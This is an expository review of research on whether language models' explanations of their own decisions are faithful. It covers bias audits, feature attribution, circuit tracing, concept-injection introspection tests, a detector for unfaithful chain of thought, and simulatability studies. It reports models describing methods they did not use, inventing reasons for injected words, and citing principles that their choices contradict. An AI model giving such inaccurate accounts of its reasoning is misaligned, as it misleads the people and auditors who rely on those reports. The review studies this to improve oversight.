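Other audits have found gaps in the opposite direction. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés in two roles, a regular recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher average estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. The male versions also used words such as "decisive", and the female ones words such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues made the wording identical, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the regular recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior expert role.

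*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) also found that six small models gave women lower scores when job advertisements used words such as "competitive". *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) found that writing the same loan records as sentences instead of a structured list affected the measured disparity between men and women.

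The choice of demographic cue matters just as much. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, using 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. One audit's results therefore apply to a particular model, task, prompt and set of cues, and don't establish that the model generally favours or disfavours a group.

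### Would feature attribution do better?

A matched-application audit is a simple form of feature attribution. It changes one feature, uses the other version of the application as the baseline, and averages the effect over many applications. Feature attribution for a single decision could give gender a score even if it was missing from the written reasons. But if gender changed the chance of approval by 3 percentage points and debt by 30, gender would probably not appear in a short list of the main factors.

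If the model reasons before answering and approves an applicant about half the time, an analyst would need roughly 2,200 runs of each version of that application to make the 0.03 effect twice its standard error. Spreading the runs over many applications is more useful for measuring the average effect, but it doesn't identify which applicants were affected.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used SHAP, an attribution method, to score how much each of 21 features affected three open-weight language models' decisions on 250 loans. This took about 440 model runs per loan, or 110,000 per model. The models' own accounts of which features mattered often disagreed with the scores. Part of this comparison was unequal, because one prompt asked whether a feature would help or hurt in general, without showing the model an application. The data contained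 no race or gender, so the experiment could not show whether attribution would have exposed discrimination.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) estimates scores from decisions that a model has already made, which takes less computation. It used GPT-4.1-nano to pick out IT workers' résumés, then scored race, gender and political orientation as well as the words in the résumés. The model had seen only résumé summaries, without the labels for race, gender and political orientation. Such scores can reveal a pattern across many decisions. But gender could get a high score even if the model never used it, just as a postcode could because it is correlated with income.

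Scores for protected features can also be too low. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives the example of Ann, who was refused a loan. Her age seems less important when the analyst groups ages into ranges, although the model is the same. Someone who wanted to hide age discrimination could choose the grouping that gave age the lowest score.

Karvonen and Marks also used attribution to estimate how much features inside the network contributed to a "yes" or "no". When models reasoned before answering, this sometimes revealed features related to race or gender that their written reasoning didn't mention. They treat the finding as exploratory because they examined few models and could have picked out patterns by chance.

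## A language model that adds one way and describes another

Researchers can check a model's account of its own method by tracing what happens inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 and correctly answered 95. When asked how it got that answer, the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the trace showed a different method.

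### Two paths to 95

The network worked along two paths at once. One path used only the last digits to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The other path estimated the size of the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The network needed both results to get the answer. If "near 92" means 88 to 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

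The last-digit path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, which the network also uses outside arithmetic problems. One text cited volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count up from 1959, so the year had to be 1995. The "6 + 9" part of the network was active there too. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its activity with that of the "9 + 9" part, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that these parts of the network add last digits.

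### How the researchers traced the sum

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training a more readable replacement for the layers that process each token separately, leaving the attention layers in place. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million units, of which about 235 are active for an average token. Many units respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. Both papers call these units "features", but they are parts of the network, not of the input.

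For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active units influenced one another and the answer. The influence of unit s on unit t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is how active s is and w is how strongly it affects t on this prompt. If the "ends in 6" unit has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the "6 + 9" unit. All the contributions to a unit add up to its total input, so the graph works like a feature attribution for every unit. The full graph is far too large to read. The researchers typically removed nine-tenths of the nodes, which lost about a fifth of the behaviour explained, and grouped similar units by hand.

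The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of one group of units at a time in the original model.

| Units reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | The answer became 98, and the "near 92" units stayed mostly active |
| "Ends in 9" | The answer became 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The "near 92" units weakened, and the last-digit path carried on |

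Suppressing the last-digit path left the rough estimate intact, which is stronger evidence against the model's explanation than the exact answers are. In the textbook method, the tens depend on what the ones add up to, so disrupting the ones should disrupt the tens too. The model would get 98 by adding the 9 to itself, but by the same logic the second answer should have been 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. An answer of 98 is also consistent with the model's explanation, since 9 + 9 also carries a 1.

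### What the trace can miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original model exactly, so on each prompt the researchers add the difference back as "error nodes", which influence other parts of the graph but have no interpretation.

The graphs also don't explain the attention layers' behaviour. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered B because it had internally marked that option as correct, but not how it had picked out 1945. Even a replacement model whose outputs perfectly matched the original's might reach them by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues found that interventions had reasonably similar effects in the two models one layer later, but that the differences grew with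 every further layer.

The network might therefore contain a carrying step that is missing from the graph. The model's explanation would still be seriously incomplete, because it omits the rough estimate.

### Why the model described carrying

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted the weights until sums came out right, whatever steps the network used. The model learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, where people explaining 36 + 59 usually write about carrying the 1 and hardly ever about adding something near 36 to something near 60. The model is therefore likely to describe the textbook method, even if the network never used it.

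People misreport their reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they had chosen by quality, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer their reasons from common beliefs about why anyone would make such a choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work when discussing whether models have access to their own inner states.

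The comparison shows that someone can give a confident, sensible reason without access to the real cause, but not that people and models produce these reasons in the same way. The shoppers were people drawing on beliefs about people, while the model drew on text about people, who add differently than it does. Nisbett and Wilson also thought that people can often report what they are thinking about, even when they can't report how they reached a decision. Whether a model can report what it is thinking about is a separate question.

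### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models could report an internal state that a researcher had put there. To get a pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activity on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named the right one.

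Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, the publicly released models reported a thought in none of 100 trials. To check whether the injection just made "yes" more likely, Lindsey also injected the patterns during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The models didn't answer yes any more often. But the result depended heavily on the prompt. When the question was only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

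A second experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* is closer to the addition example because the question is about an earlier answer. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey injected the "bread" pattern into the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. The reply therefore depended on the network's earlier activity, but the reason it gave was false.

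### Finding a change without naming it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, gave three smaller models a different task. The prompt contained ten labelled tokens, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to output that token's label, or "none" if there was no injection.

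| Study | Model | Detected or located the injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 4–54%, depending on the layer | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4–32%, depending on the layer | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 54% | Not tested | 11% |
| Zou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | Not tested | 37% |
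| Zou and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | 66% | Not tested | 12% |

Qwen3-235B named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple". If the model could partly read the injected concept, its mistakes should be related to that concept, such as "flour" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal is followed by a made-up story. The correct names could come from the injection itself, which makes a model more likely to talk about the concept.

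*Latent Introspection* reports some evidence that a model's reports can reflect the content of an injected concept. Telling a model accurately how such introspection might work raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms. Its reports also carried more information about which of nine concepts had been injected, rising from 0.62 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would need 3.17 bits, so the reports were informative but far from reliable. Lederman and Mahowald object that this design can't clearly separate recognising a concept from being pushed to say it.

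Some of the detections may reflect a tendency to agree with odd suggestions. At one setting where Qwen3-235B detected injections well, it also agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the detection rate at that setting, so this tendency doesn't explain all of the detections.

The ten-token task handles this problem better, because a model can't pick the right token just by tending to say yes. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. But Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the scores would probably be lower for concepts in general. The labels also mattered a lot. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" on 97% of untouched prompts when the labels were letters in order, but on only 13% when they were shuffled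 digits.

Zou and colleagues also found that different parts of the network affect the two halves of the answer. A group of 32 attention heads, each with its own set of attention weights, affected whether the model reported a change. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When they redirected these later heads to a different token, the models most often reported that token instead.

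### Introspection or a general alarm

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting that something is unusual, without representing its own internal state. To distinguish these possibilities, they added a third kind of trial. Instead of injecting a thought, they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer, both models failed to tell prompt manipulation from injection.

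Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection, as long as the report depends on the change through an internal route. When they put the concept words into the text without injecting anything, the models rarely picked out those positions. This suggests that the models are somewhat sensitive to internal changes in particular, though these were different models on a different task.

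Part of the disagreement is about what to call introspection. For explaining decisions, what a model can report matters more than whether the report is called introspection. If a model can report only that something inside it is unusual, a loan applicant can't learn from that report whether debt or postcode led to the refusal.

Recent results also suggest that models can fail to report even states that affect their behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a "pain" state that changed what a model did and that researchers could still detect where the answer formed. However the question was asked, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. After training, the same model could name the state without error, so the information was available but the model didn't use it in its ordinary reports.

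*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) traces the ability to detect injections mainly to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey similarly found that models without this stage detected injections no more often than expected from their rate of false alarms.

### Training models to explain themselves

Further training might teach a model to report its own workings, even if ordinary training doesn't. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights that learned through such training to report injected concepts. It correctly named "volcano", a concept that had not appeared in that training.

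Singh and colleagues discuss a test that is closer to explaining a decision. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, such as how much price should count. The models then reported those weights accurately, which the researchers could check because they had trained the weights in. The reports could still come from stored facts about the model's preferences rather than from observing a decision as it happens.

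For most decisions, nobody has a correct explanation to train on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used feature attribution to produce approximate explanations. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's own prediction fell. For example, a model might give "I hate waking up early" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but only 0.40 when "hate" is blanked out. "Hate" then scores 0.55, and if no other word scores higher, the model learns to give it as its explanation.

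Doi and colleagues trained two models on 50,000 such explanations, in three styles. The model either named the most important word, blanked it out, or changed one word to reverse its own prediction. An explanation passed if making the edit it implied changed the prediction. The table gives the pass rates for the larger model, which has 13 billion weights, before and after training.

| Style | Sentiment of posts | Whether one sentence follows from another | News topics |
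|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Change a word | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both models, the pass rate rose in 15 of 18 comparisons. Training on the correct answers without explanations mostly had little effect or lowered the pass rate, so the explanations caused the improvement. The rates look low partly because a single word often isn't decisive. For the smaller model, blanking out even the highest-scoring word changed the prediction in only 34% of the sentiment examples used for training. After training, the words this model named passed 30% of the time on new posts.

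Some of the gains carried over to new cases. The training explanations each named one word, but the smaller model's pass rate when it could name any number of words also rose, from 21.6% to 45.1%. Training on one style of explanation improved the others, and for one style the gains extended to tasks outside the training. However, the training and the test both rely on changing words, so the models may have learned to predict the outcome of a deletion test. Their explanations would then share that test's weaknesses, such as missing overdetermined causes.

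### Does the model have an advantage?

A trained model might explain itself well because it can use information from inside its own network, which researchers call privileged access. Or it might have learned general facts about its behaviour that any other model could learn. To tell these apart, researchers usually train a second model on the same data about the first and see which one explains the first better.

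*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied this test to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, training each to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers. Both improved substantially on new cases, including conversations from a source not used in training. But each model learned to predict the other just as well as itself, so there was no sign of privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a similar result, in which models were no better at predicting the randomness setting used to generate their own text than the settings used by other models.

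*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found the opposite for three kinds of explanation of a model's internal processes. Models trained to explain themselves did better than other models trained to explain them, and models more similar to the one being explained generally explained it better. Mayne and colleagues also found an advantage for self-explanations without this training. The results may conflict because examples of a model's behaviour are enough to teach another model what it will do, but not what happens inside it. An applicant or auditor who only needs an accurate explanation could get it from a second model if that model is equally accurate.

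### Turning internal states into words

Researchers can also describe a model's internal activity in words without relying on the model's own account. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked what other symptom to check. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, but units associated with it became active, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of another possible diagnosis. The units labeled "preeclampsia" therefore affected the answer.

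Choosing such labels by hand is slow. The Jacobian lens, which Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use to study written reasoning, automates the translation. It first measures how small changes in a middle layer affect the last layer, averaged over a large collection of ordinary text. This gives a table of numbers, J. For an internal state h, the lens then calculates

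word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

Multiplying by J converts the state into the form used by the last layer. The norm step rescales it, W is the table the model normally uses to score each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of words, not a sentence giving reasons. The state makes the model more likely to output these words, now or later. J is an average over many texts, so it can be wrong about a particular one.

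Wang and colleagues compared pairs of faithful and unfaithful chains of thought for the same question, looking for words that distinguished the internal states behind them. During faithful reasoning, the states stayed closer to words about the question's context, and words about checking became more prominent towards the end. During unfaithful reasoning, words about explaining and reporting dominated. A simple classifier used these patterns to detect unfaithful reasoning.

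The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing scores 0.5. The method averaged 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1 across five datasets. A language model that judged only Qwen3's written reasoning averaged 0.575. Wang and colleagues report that the method also generalised to different datasets and model families. Performance was uneven, however, with a simpler version scoring 0.83 on one dataset and 0.60 on difficult biology questions.

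The detector also needs examples that someone has labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and it can learn any mistakes in those labels. Even in arithmetic, where the right description is unusually clear, Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled some units. Based on examples of text, they thought a unit that adds 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They found the mistake by mapping the unit's activity across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but no such complete map exists for a concept like creditworthiness.

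## Predicting a model's next answer from highlighted text or written reasons

Researchers can trace few decisions through a network in detail, but they can test any explanation by checking whether it helps readers predict the model's next answer. Mayne and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. The car could continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. Someone who believed this explanation would expect the same choice if the men and women changed places, but in that version GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

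Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, and it too had cited a principle of not taking action to harm people. Both models chose the outcome in which the men died each time, which fits a preference for saving women much better than a principle of not acting. But each model answered each version only once, and the example was picked from thousands, so chance could partly explain the result. Researchers need many such pairs to find out how often explanations mislead.

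### Measuring how much an explanation helps

Mayne and colleagues used counterfactual simulation, with a second language model predicting the first one's answer to a slightly changed question. The simulatability gain is the difference that the explanation makes to this predictor's accuracy:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

A predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain only 5 points, so the researchers also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

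normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If explanations raise predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of the 30 points needed to reach perfect accuracy, so the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. A normalised gain of zero means that the explanations made no difference to accuracy, and a negative one means that predictors did better without them.

The result depends on how the researchers choose the new questions. Changing one detail at a time can produce impossible cases. An earlier automated method that Mayne and colleagues tried generated a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. If the new question is too different, the predictor has to know things that no reasonable explanation would mention. In an example they cite, a model's explanation states that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea. To predict the model's answer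 to whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the predictor needs to know the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

They therefore paired real records that differed in at most two features. They took 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. Six covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing, and the seventh contained generated driving dilemmas.

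### Results for 18 models

Explanations from all 18 models helped. The table shows the models with the lowest and highest normalised gains, along with three of the strongest models in the study. Accuracy is the average for five predictors.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
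| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

Larger Qwen models wrote more useful explanations than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Usefulness depended more on the subject than on model size. Averaged across the models, the normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas. All the Gemma 3 models had negative gains on the dilemmas, including −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B, so a predictor would have done better without their explanations.

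No explanation could make prediction perfect, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues asked two models every new question repeatedly and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always chose the model's most common answer. The highest possible normalised gain was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while both models' explanations achieved about 35%. Randomness therefore did not cause most of the shortfall from 100%.

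The gain also depends on which model reads the explanation. The weakest predictor, Qwen 3 32B, improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, and the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, from 79.4% to 84.2%. Their normalised gains were about 34% and 23%, so explanations helped the stronger predictor less even after accounting for its higher starting score.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the model's next answer wrong after reading it. The rate of highly misleading explanations was between 5% and 9% for the frontier models they list, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2, and reached 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. This definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation. They would have gotten some of the answers wrong anyway, so "misleading" is too strong a word for some cases.

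To see which features were involved, the researchers calculated a relative risk, the rate of misleading explanations when a feature changed divided by the rate when it didn't. Rates of 9% and 6%, for example, would give a relative risk of 1.5. One task was to judge from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The relative risk was about 1.3 for occupation and about 1.0 for sex, race and age. For education, the paper gives 1.4 in one place and 1.6 in another. The researchers conclude that models mostly struggled to describe how they used relevant features, and that the misleading explanations were not mainly attempts to hide social bias.

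The result is some evidence against a large hidden effect of race or sex in this task, but it can't rule out a smaller one. Each pair differs in at most two features, so when race changes, at most one other feature does. If race had no effect on the model's answers, those pairs should probably be easier to predict than average, with a relative risk below 1. A relative risk of 1.0 could therefore reflect some influence of race that the explanations left out.

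In one of the income pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that a White woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, citing mainly her executive job. It gave the opposite answer when the record described her as Black and divorced. Its first explanation didn't mention race or marital status, and all the predictors expected the same answer for the second version. But both features changed together and the model answered each version only once, so we can't tell from this pair which feature mattered, if either did.

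### Explanations from other models

Without explanations, the predictors expected the model to change its answer too often. When the model's answer had stayed the same, the predictor Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of cases without explanations and 20.4% with them. Mayne and colleagues take this to mean that explanations corrected the predictors' errors. But perhaps any confident argument for the first answer would have made the predictors stick to it, whether or not the argument described the model.

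One test swapped explanations between models. When two models from different families gave the same answer to a question, a predictor received one model's explanation and had to predict the other model's next answer. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered that an employee was likely to leave her job soon. GPT-5.2's main reason was that she had been there for less than three years, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was that her salary and position were low for her age and education. In the next question, she had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now answered that she would stay, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still answered that she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

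The average difference was much smaller. The table shows the normalised gain for each family of models.

| Family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped more in predicting its next answer than another model's explanation did, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. The result held even for the Gemma models, which write no reasoning before they answer, so their explanations had no such text to draw on.

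But other models' explanations still provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, even though those models were explaining their own answers rather than the tested model's. An outside model that had studied hundreds of the tested model's decisions might have done better, so the experiment doesn't show that self-explanations beat the best available outside explanation.

### Highlighted sentences, single words and written reasoning

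Hong and Roth used the same kind of test to compare feature attributions with self-explanations. They gave three small models 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. The models answered with a phrase from the passage, or "NA" if the passage contained no answer. An attribution method altered parts of the passage and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's answer. GPT-5 mini then predicted the model's answer to the second question. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

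| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence and its highest-scoring word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Post-hoc rationale | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Fluent rewrite of the attribution | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

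One question was who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. The highest-scoring word was "Arthur", which is part of the answer (Arthur Woolf) but is almost no help in predicting how the model will answer a different question. The highest-scoring sentence was more informative. According to it, Woolf invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in 1804 and patented the engine in 1805.

That sentence could help the predictor without revealing anything about the model. If the second question asked when Woolf invented the method, the predictor could read 1804 from the sentence. According to the paper, the predictor sees the original input, but the prompts printed there contain the questions, the first answer and the explanation, not the passage. A highlighted sentence would then give the predictor part of a passage that only the model had seen. This could also explain why the fluent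 rewrites did so badly. The rewrite for the engine question kept Woolf's name and the patent but left out the 1804 invention.

Hong and Roth checked whether randomly chosen sentences would help as much as the highest-scoring ones. For Llama, random sentences added 4.5 points and the highest-scoring ones added 16.9, so the attribution method had found something useful. But a sentence that answers one question may be more likely than a random one to answer another, so this result doesn't prove that the highest-scoring sentences helped by revealing how the model worked.

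The highlighted sentences look weaker in two further experiments. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, they added only 3.9 points for Llama, while chains of thought still added 17.9. Hong and Roth also trained a small "student" model to copy each model's answers, with or without the explanations as extra training material. The student had access to the passage when it answered new questions. Training on the highlighted sentences changed its accuracy by no more than a point. Chains of thought added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral, while post-hoc rationales added 4.3 for Mistral. Highlighted text may therefore do little to help a predictor that already has the passage, although training on explanations is a different task from reading one to make a prediction.

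Chains of thought are sometimes less useful than a model's ordinary explanations, as with the Qwen 3 models in the study by Mayne and colleagues. Those models' chains of thought averaged 722 words and their explanations 135, so the important criteria may have been harder to find in the chains of thought. For the Wikipedia questions, both kinds of text were only a few sentences long.

Attributions have done better in tests that alter the input directly. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge whether pairs of records, such as one for a Nikon D850 and one for a Nikon D750, described the same thing. The models also scored how much each part of the records had mattered. These self-reported scores were often unstable and only weakly faithful. When asked how they had arrived at the scores, the models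 gave largely inconsistent accounts. Established attribution methods, which change the records and rerun the model, produced more trustworthy scores.

The comparison somewhat favours those methods because it tests faithfulness by masking the highest-scoring features, which is close to how some of them compute their scores. Those methods also need many runs of the model for each explanation. Teofili and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model first lists the features it rates as important and a program then tests changes to them. They report explanations of similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation.

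### One model's reasoning, another model's answers

Hong and Roth also swapped chains of thought between models. Each column of the table shows the gain in predicting one model's answers, in percentage points of exact matches.

| Reasoning written by | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +24.0 | +16.3 | +20.1 |
| Mistral | +19.0 | +18.4 | +21.8 |
| Qwen | +22.8 | +17.4 | +22.3 |

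A model's own reasoning best predicted its exact answers, but another model's reasoning provided 79% to 98% of the improvement in prediction. On a second measure, which gives credit for partly matching answers, Mistral's reasoning predicted Qwen's answers slightly better than Qwen's own reasoning did. Hong and Roth conclude that the reasoning conveys mostly information about the task and some information specific to the model.

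Two examples show what that information can be. In one, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the model's reasoning, the predictor guessed 1890. It then learned from the reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, so it changed its answer to "NA", which matched the model's.

In the other example, the question was who had supposedly killed Tugh Temür, a fourteenth-century Mongol emperor. According to the reasoning, El Temür had supposedly poisoned someone else, Kusala. After reading this, the predictor changed its prediction from "El Temür", which was correct, to "NA". The model had answered "El Temür", apparently by confusing the two victims. The reasoning gave the predictor better information about the passage but did not reveal the model's mistake, so the prediction got worse.

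### Information about the task or about the model

Mayne and colleagues have good reason to treat these gains as a sign of faithfulness. Someone who learns that a model relied on age should be better at predicting its answers about older and younger patients. Testing thousands of varied pairs also gives a false explanation many chances to lead to wrong predictions. The test is more practical than planting hints, which works only when the hints change the model's answers, and they do so less and less in newer models.

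But an explanation can improve predictions without being about the model at all. A predictor that knows little about heart disease will probably get better at predicting any competent model's diagnoses after reading a page from a cardiology textbook, though the page contains no information about how a particular model reached them. A self-explanation that merely repeats textbook knowledge would improve predictions in the same way. If this happened often, we would expect the large gains that other models' explanations produce.

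However, models that learned from similar text may well use similar criteria, which could also explain those gains. If two models both rely on chest pain and age, an accurate explanation of one is also accurate for the other, so swapping the explanations should make little difference. The shared 88% to 95% could be textbook knowledge, a true description of both models, or a mixture, and the swap can't show which. Only the extra 1.7 to 4.3 points from a model's own explanation are clearly specific to that model. A more revealing test would use only new questions on which the two models disagree, as they did about the employee, because general knowledge of the task can't predict both answers.

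An explanation can also be faithful without improving predictions. In one driving dilemma, where the two groups differed only in gender, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to choose. If that was true, the explanation couldn't have helped a reader predict the next choice. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't judge such an explanation with their test, since they would have to ask the model repeatedly to see whether its choices varied.

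The size of the gain is therefore good evidence of how much an explanation helps a particular predictor on particular questions, but weaker evidence of how faithfully it describes the model. A useful explanation may be enough for someone who needs to anticipate a model's decisions, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether the model used race, especially if race rarely changes the answer.

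### People as predictors

All the predictors so far were language models. An earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), also tested 28 student volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Across about 700 questions, this difference in accuracy may well be due to chance.

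The explanations helped when they contained a rule that applied to the new question. They helped less when the question changed a condition the explanation didn't cover. For example, GPT-4's answer to one question was that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley, partly because they have a different shape and weight. The new question was about Oscars modified to have the right size, shape and weight. On questions that changed a condition like this, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

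Some explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a plausible detail can lead someone to abandon a correct prediction.

Language models appeared to gain much more from the explanations than people did, with accuracy rising by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 30 for GPT-3.5. But the models could decline to answer, which counted as wrong, while people always had to choose. In one condition, explanations raised the share of questions that GPT-4.1 attempted from 76.8% to 91.9%. Its overall accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.9%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. The explanations mainly led it to attempt more questions. Most of the extra answers were right, but it might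 have gotten many of them right without an explanation if it had been forced to choose.

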